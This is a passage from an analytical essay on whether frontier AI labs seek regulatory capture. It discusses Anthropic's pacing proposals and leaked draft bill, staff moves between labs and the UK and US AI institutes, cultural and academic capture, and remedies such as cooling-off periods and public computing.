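In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though he acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) says that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed within hours, and argues that the word "frontier" in Amodei's plan "functions like a moat".

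Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a suspicious reader could take as an admission that pacing protects incumbents. If every company had to slow down in proportion, the leaders would keep their lead. But a limit that applied only to the most capable models would hold back the leaders and let others catch up. The effect of pacing on competition therefore depends on which companies the limit applies to, and the September essay left much of that unspecified.

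Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, was more specific and fits the moat theory poorly. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). Officials would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to them or to the independent evaluators (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI.

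A company trying to keep out competitors would want demanding tests and a regulator able to refuse permission. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let a newcomer hire the cheapest auditor it could find and release its model without anyone's permission. Safety advocates attacked the bill for that weakness, so their complaint was closer to corrosive capture than to the use of regulation to keep out competitors. Hashim thought that Anthropic was trying to protect itself after being targeted by the executive branch, and the Fable shutdown makes that explanation plausible. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill.

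In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with stronger elements, including required testing and audits and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI also wants pacing, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proposal closest to a true licence came from a legislator, Senator Adam Schiff. His MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, Transformer reported in December, but Congress has not passed it.

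### Three replies to the critics

Supporters of licensing can answer the fixed-cost objection by proposing to exempt small developers, as Altman did in 2023, but it is hard to decide where to set the threshold. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but as training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing. Regulators then have to either lower the threshold, which brings in smaller firms, or leave dangerous models unlicensed. An exemption based on revenue would protect start-ups more reliably, but a small company's model could be just as dangerous as a large one's.

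Another reply is that the cost of training already keeps most firms out, so a licence would add little. If a frontier training run costs $1 billion, to take another invented figure, $20 million of compliance adds 2%. This is a good answer for companies that train frontier models from scratch, but a weaker one for the many others that could start from a model whose weights are public. The Chinese lab Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and the best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading closed ones. A start-up can adapt such a model without paying for the original training, so the licence might be its largest remaining barrier. A licensing law that covers modified and openly released models would threaten these competitors, but exempting those models could leave a large gap in a safety rule.

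Supporters also point out that companies opposed to regulation benefit from alleging capture. In October 2025 the White House's David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Amodei lists this among the accusations his company has faced for supporting regulation. An investor in AI start-ups, or a large lab that would rather have no rules, can use such an accusation to oppose a safety law while appearing to defend small firms. That is a reason to ask accusers for evidence, though their financial interest doesn't make the accusation false.

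### Do the labs want a moat?

On the evidence so far, the charge of capture most clearly fails Carpenter and Moss's requirement to show a policy shift. No federal law requires a licence for frontier models. The closest thing to a licensing requirement is the system behind the Fable shutdown, which cost a leading lab weeks of business. Critics can therefore allege, at most, an attempt at capture.

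Even critics who allege only an attempt at capture need to explain what the public interest is. They could argue that a licence harms the public if a cheaper rule would prevent as much damage and allow more competition. That claim could be refuted, because researchers could compare what the required tests catch with what they cost small developers. It would also keep critics from treating every cost to a start-up as a public harm, since an expensive test that reliably caught dangerous models could be worth having even if it left fewer competitors.

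The labs' actions are easy to document, since Altman testified, Amodei published his plans and Anthropic circulated a bill, but their intent is much less clear. They would profit from fewer competitors, but they also say they fear the technology, and advocacy groups with no commercial stake have asked for similar rules. Anthropic admitted evaluators before any law required it, which is mild evidence of sincerity, though a rich company can afford to do so. Its October draft is better evidence against the theory that the labs want licensing in order to block competitors, because it would have kept out so few.

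The labs' lobbying over the details of future bills should be better evidence of their motives than another call for regulation. A lab that lobbied to remove an exemption for small developers, or to exempt its own existing models from tests that newcomers had to pass, would struggle to justify this on safety grounds. Internal documents that discussed a rule's effect on rivals would be stronger evidence. Without such evidence, the claim that the labs want licences in order to shut out competitors is reasonable but unproven.

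## Staff moves between labs and government, and industry's hold on AI expertise

Any AI rule, strict or lenient, needs officials who understand frontier models. Most people with that knowledge work for AI companies, used to work for them, or could earn far more by joining them. The industry could therefore influence a regulatory agency through the agency's staff and the research they read, without lobbying over any particular clause.

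### How a revolving door can bias a regulator

Officials recruited from industry may keep its assumptions and their loyalty to old colleagues. Officials may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Former officials may use their friendships and inside knowledge to get their new employer a hearing that others can't get.

Economists have found evidence of the last two effects. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that this leniency lowered the quality of patents. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when the senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients had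 evidently been paying for their connection to the senator.

A rival hypothesis predicts stricter enforcement, because officials who want a good job later have to prove their skill. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, tested this on 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. Across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, the lawyers' career paths mostly fitted this hypothesis, though some evidence suggested leniency among those based in Washington.

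The difference may lie in what the future employer wants. A law firm hires a former enforcement lawyer for skill, and a tough record demonstrates it, while a company seeking patents gains directly from a lenient examiner. Both incentives are present in AI testing. A government researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model shows a skill that labs pay for, but an official deciding whether to publish that flaw is closer to the patent examiner's position.

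### Moves at the British and American institutes

Staff have moved in both directions between labs and government. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution rather than a job at a lab.

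The US AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, oversaw agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and left in February 2025, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

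The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in April 2026 it picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal after four days to his ties to Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that the department had changed its mind. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

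Anthropic also hired two prominent policy figures from outside the institutes, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who co-led the state's Frontier AI Working Group. Anthropic says he became a trustee of the company in January 2026, and the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) reports that he became the company's global affairs chief in August. He had earlier written a chapter for Carpenter and Moss's book on preventing capture.

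Matt Clifford, who wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, joined Anthropic around the start of September to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, but Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA after five days (Stan 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). He said he didn't want the new job to distract from the agency's work, while the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out.

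None of these accounts gives an example of a staff move changing a test, report or decision at either institute. Kelly's institute reached agreements with both Anthropic, which later hired her, and OpenAI. A critic who finds this suspicious would need to show that Anthropic got easier terms or that talks about a job began while she was in office. Burns's removal suggests that a connection to a lab can also count against an official.

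The clearest change at either institute came in 2026, when the American one stopped publishing its assessments. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and White House officials recently asked its staff to report to them informally, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics fear that the White House will mute findings to please the industry. But OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complains that the centre no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which American labs have no obvious reason to want hidden. Political control explains why the centre stopped publishing at least as well as capture by industry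 does.

### Bodies without binding powers

A company has less to gain from capturing a body that can't make it do anything. British ministers created their institute in November 2023 without legislation. It cannot compel a lab to disclose information, require changes to a model or block a release, and labs can stop cooperating at any time, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it, described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

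Labs could still benefit from influence over an advisory body, because a favourable government report reassures customers and legislators, and voluntary test methods may later become law. Labs can also withdraw their cooperation, which gives an institute reason to avoid offending them, whoever works there. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the American testing agreements of 2024 as a sign that companies had persuaded the government to regulate "in lockstep with" their own experts. However, the American government's institute had little alternative to an agreement, because no law gave it access to the models.

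Some labs have gone further and let private evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In both arrangements the lab decides whom to admit, so an evaluator that displeased it could lose the access its work depends on.

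Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. But those examiners can legally demand records, while METR has only the access Anthropic grants. Working alongside a company can also affect examiners' judgement. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for a confidential report and found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks.

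### Cultural capture

James Kwak tried to explain deference of this kind in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book. Before the crash of 2008, American financial regulators often took the banks' side, and Kwak thought that bribes and hopes of a job were not enough to explain it. The three influences he identified work in different ways:

- **Identity.** Regulators more readily accept arguments from people they see as members of their own group. An official who identifies with sophisticated financiers may see a consumer advocate as an outsider.
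- **Status.** They defer to people with more wealth, prestige or apparent intelligence.
- **Relationships.** They trust people they meet often, and want to keep their good opinion.

These influences matter most when a question is complicated and the evidence doesn't settle it, because officials then have to rely more on who is making the argument. Much of AI policy is like that, and some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that the labs already received deference because of their prestige. To tell whether officials are deferring to prestige or are persuaded by a good argument, a researcher could compare how they respond to the same evidence from a lab employee and from a less prestigious source.

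### Money, computers and academic research

Officials can consult academics instead, but academics may depend on industry too. In the same book, Luigi Zingales argues in *Preventing Economists' Capture* that economists face pressures much like those on regulators. Companies control data that economists need and offer them consulting work, and journal editors may have similar ties. In a sample of papers on executive pay, he found that economists outside business schools were less likely to defend how much executives were paid. That fits his argument, but economists who already admired business may have been more likely to choose business schools.

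Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla made a similar charge against AI research in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which likened technology companies' funding of universities to the tobacco industry's. Of the AI professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, 52% had received money from large technology companies. The figure predates ChatGPT and doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

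Industry's share looks much smaller in a newer count. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded about 10% of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, and that their share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Public and nonprofit institutions were the main funders. This is compatible with the earlier figure because a professor can take a company's grant for one project and public money for the next. The study also found that industry-funded papers had more influence on other researchers, so the companies' share of influence may exceed their share of papers.

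Industry's hold on computing power is much firmer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in its data set rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. An academic who wants to study how a frontier model learns may therefore need a company's permission or computers, even with a public grant.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that academic research now trails industry's agenda. The authors searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI venues in 2025 and found only ten on threats to users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills. Company documents also neglected these topics. Industry capture is one of five explanations they suggest, and they acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perception. Addiction is harder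 to measure than a toxic sentence, so researchers who need publications might avoid it even without encouragement from companies.

### Beliefs in the Senate and the language of safety

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for industry's beliefs among legislators by analysing about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Ten witnesses represented the technology industry, but the paper gives the total number of witnesses as 16 in one place and 21 in another. Leach found that industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs that senators shared: that AI has enormous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are defending American values.

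Some senators repeated the companies' claims without their caveats. Sam Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer but could not yet do so. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also dismissed a pause in development, saying it wouldn't happen, though he knew experts had called for one.

These examples are better evidence that senators agreed with industry than that industry influenced them. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's William Dally that the AI genie is out of the bottle with the same metaphor from Senator Cory Booker, but Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third. Senators may have held such views before any company spoke to them, and optimism about AI is not a sign of capture if it is correct. Leach also doesn't show that these beliefs led the subcommittee to weaken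 or drop a bill.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use the language and tools of safety to resist regulation. It distinguishes mechanisms of avoidance, which put conduct outside existing rules, from those of change, which influence future rules. End-to-end encryption, an example of avoidance, protects users' messages but also spares a company the cost of answering requests for messages it can't read. Evaluations of AI models can work as a mechanism of change. In 2024 Dario Amodei cited the "nascency" of evaluation science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early, and OpenAI had earlier urged the government to focus on developing such tests. Companies can then offer their own voluntary standards while the science matures.

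Yew and Judge do not claim that these tools fail to protect people. A tool can be useful against regulation even if the company built it for another reason, and inferring intent from effects would repeat Stigler's mistake. The argument that the science is immature can also be right, since a law requiring unreliable tests might give false assurance. The argument would look more like a pretext if a company kept making it after the tests became reliable, or opposed public funding to improve them.

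Under Carpenter and Moss's test, shared beliefs alone are not capture. The funding figures show plenty of action by companies but little about their intent, and none of these studies connects a belief to a harmful rule. Critics answer that a weak rule harms the public just as much whether companies planted the idea behind it or officials thought of it themselves. That is true, but the cause affects the remedy, since restricting corporate grants would do little about a belief officials formed on their own.

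### Philanthropic funders

Capture can also serve groups outside the regulated industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens many established groups, including doctors, lawyers and media companies, which could use a regulator to protect themselves. Critics have made a similar charge against the philanthropists who fund AI safety. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The critics thought the fellows would shift attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he may have had a financial interest.

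Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about companies paying for congressional staff, and a foundation that does so deserves the same suspicion. The funding is deliberate, and safety funders openly hope to influence policy, but the other parts of the test for capture are harder to meet. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that enthusiasm for AI safety changed the EU's AI Act. In the April 2021 draft, "safety" mostly concerned people's health and rights, but by December 2023 the wording gave more attention to the safety of AI itself. The paper does not link the change to any funder, and ChatGPT's release between the two versions gave legislators their own reason to worry about general-purpose models. The new concern also did not simply replace the old one, since the final law kept its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

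Funders who sincerely believe in their cause can still push policy away from the public interest. But to show capture, critics would have to show that attention to catastrophic risk left the public worse protected, and that officials would have chosen differently without the fellows.

### Remedies and their cost in expertise

Cooling-off periods stop officials from joining or lobbying for companies they oversaw, usually for a year or two. They reduce the temptation to please a future employer, and they give personal connections time to fade. They also make public jobs less attractive, especially in AI, where a researcher's knowledge can go out of date within a year. If the SEC result carries over to AI, a long ban would also remove one of officials' reasons to test models rigorously. A ban only on contacting former colleagues would hurt recruitment less and would directly address privileged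 access.

Governments would do better to appoint people with ties to AI labs, publish their financial interests and keep them out of decisions about their former employers than to exclude them all. After the Commerce Department dropped Burns, his replacement left within months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. Clifford's case suggests that approving safeguards privately is not enough, since MPs wanted to see the assessments behind them.

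Higher pay would help a regulator keep experts without restricting anyone's career. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Governments are unlikely to match the labs' salaries, but some researchers will accept less for public work if the gap is not too large.

Public computing resources would let academics study questions that companies prefer to ignore. They could also subsidise the industry if governments rent the machines from large technology companies and favour the same kinds of research as those companies. Leach cites a similar warning from Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, about a national research infrastructure recommended by a commission that Google's former chief executive chaired. Scientists with no stake in those companies should therefore choose the projects. As a check on shared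 assumptions, a regulator could also hire from universities and older safety-critical industries such as aviation, and assign someone to argue against the labs' view before it decides.
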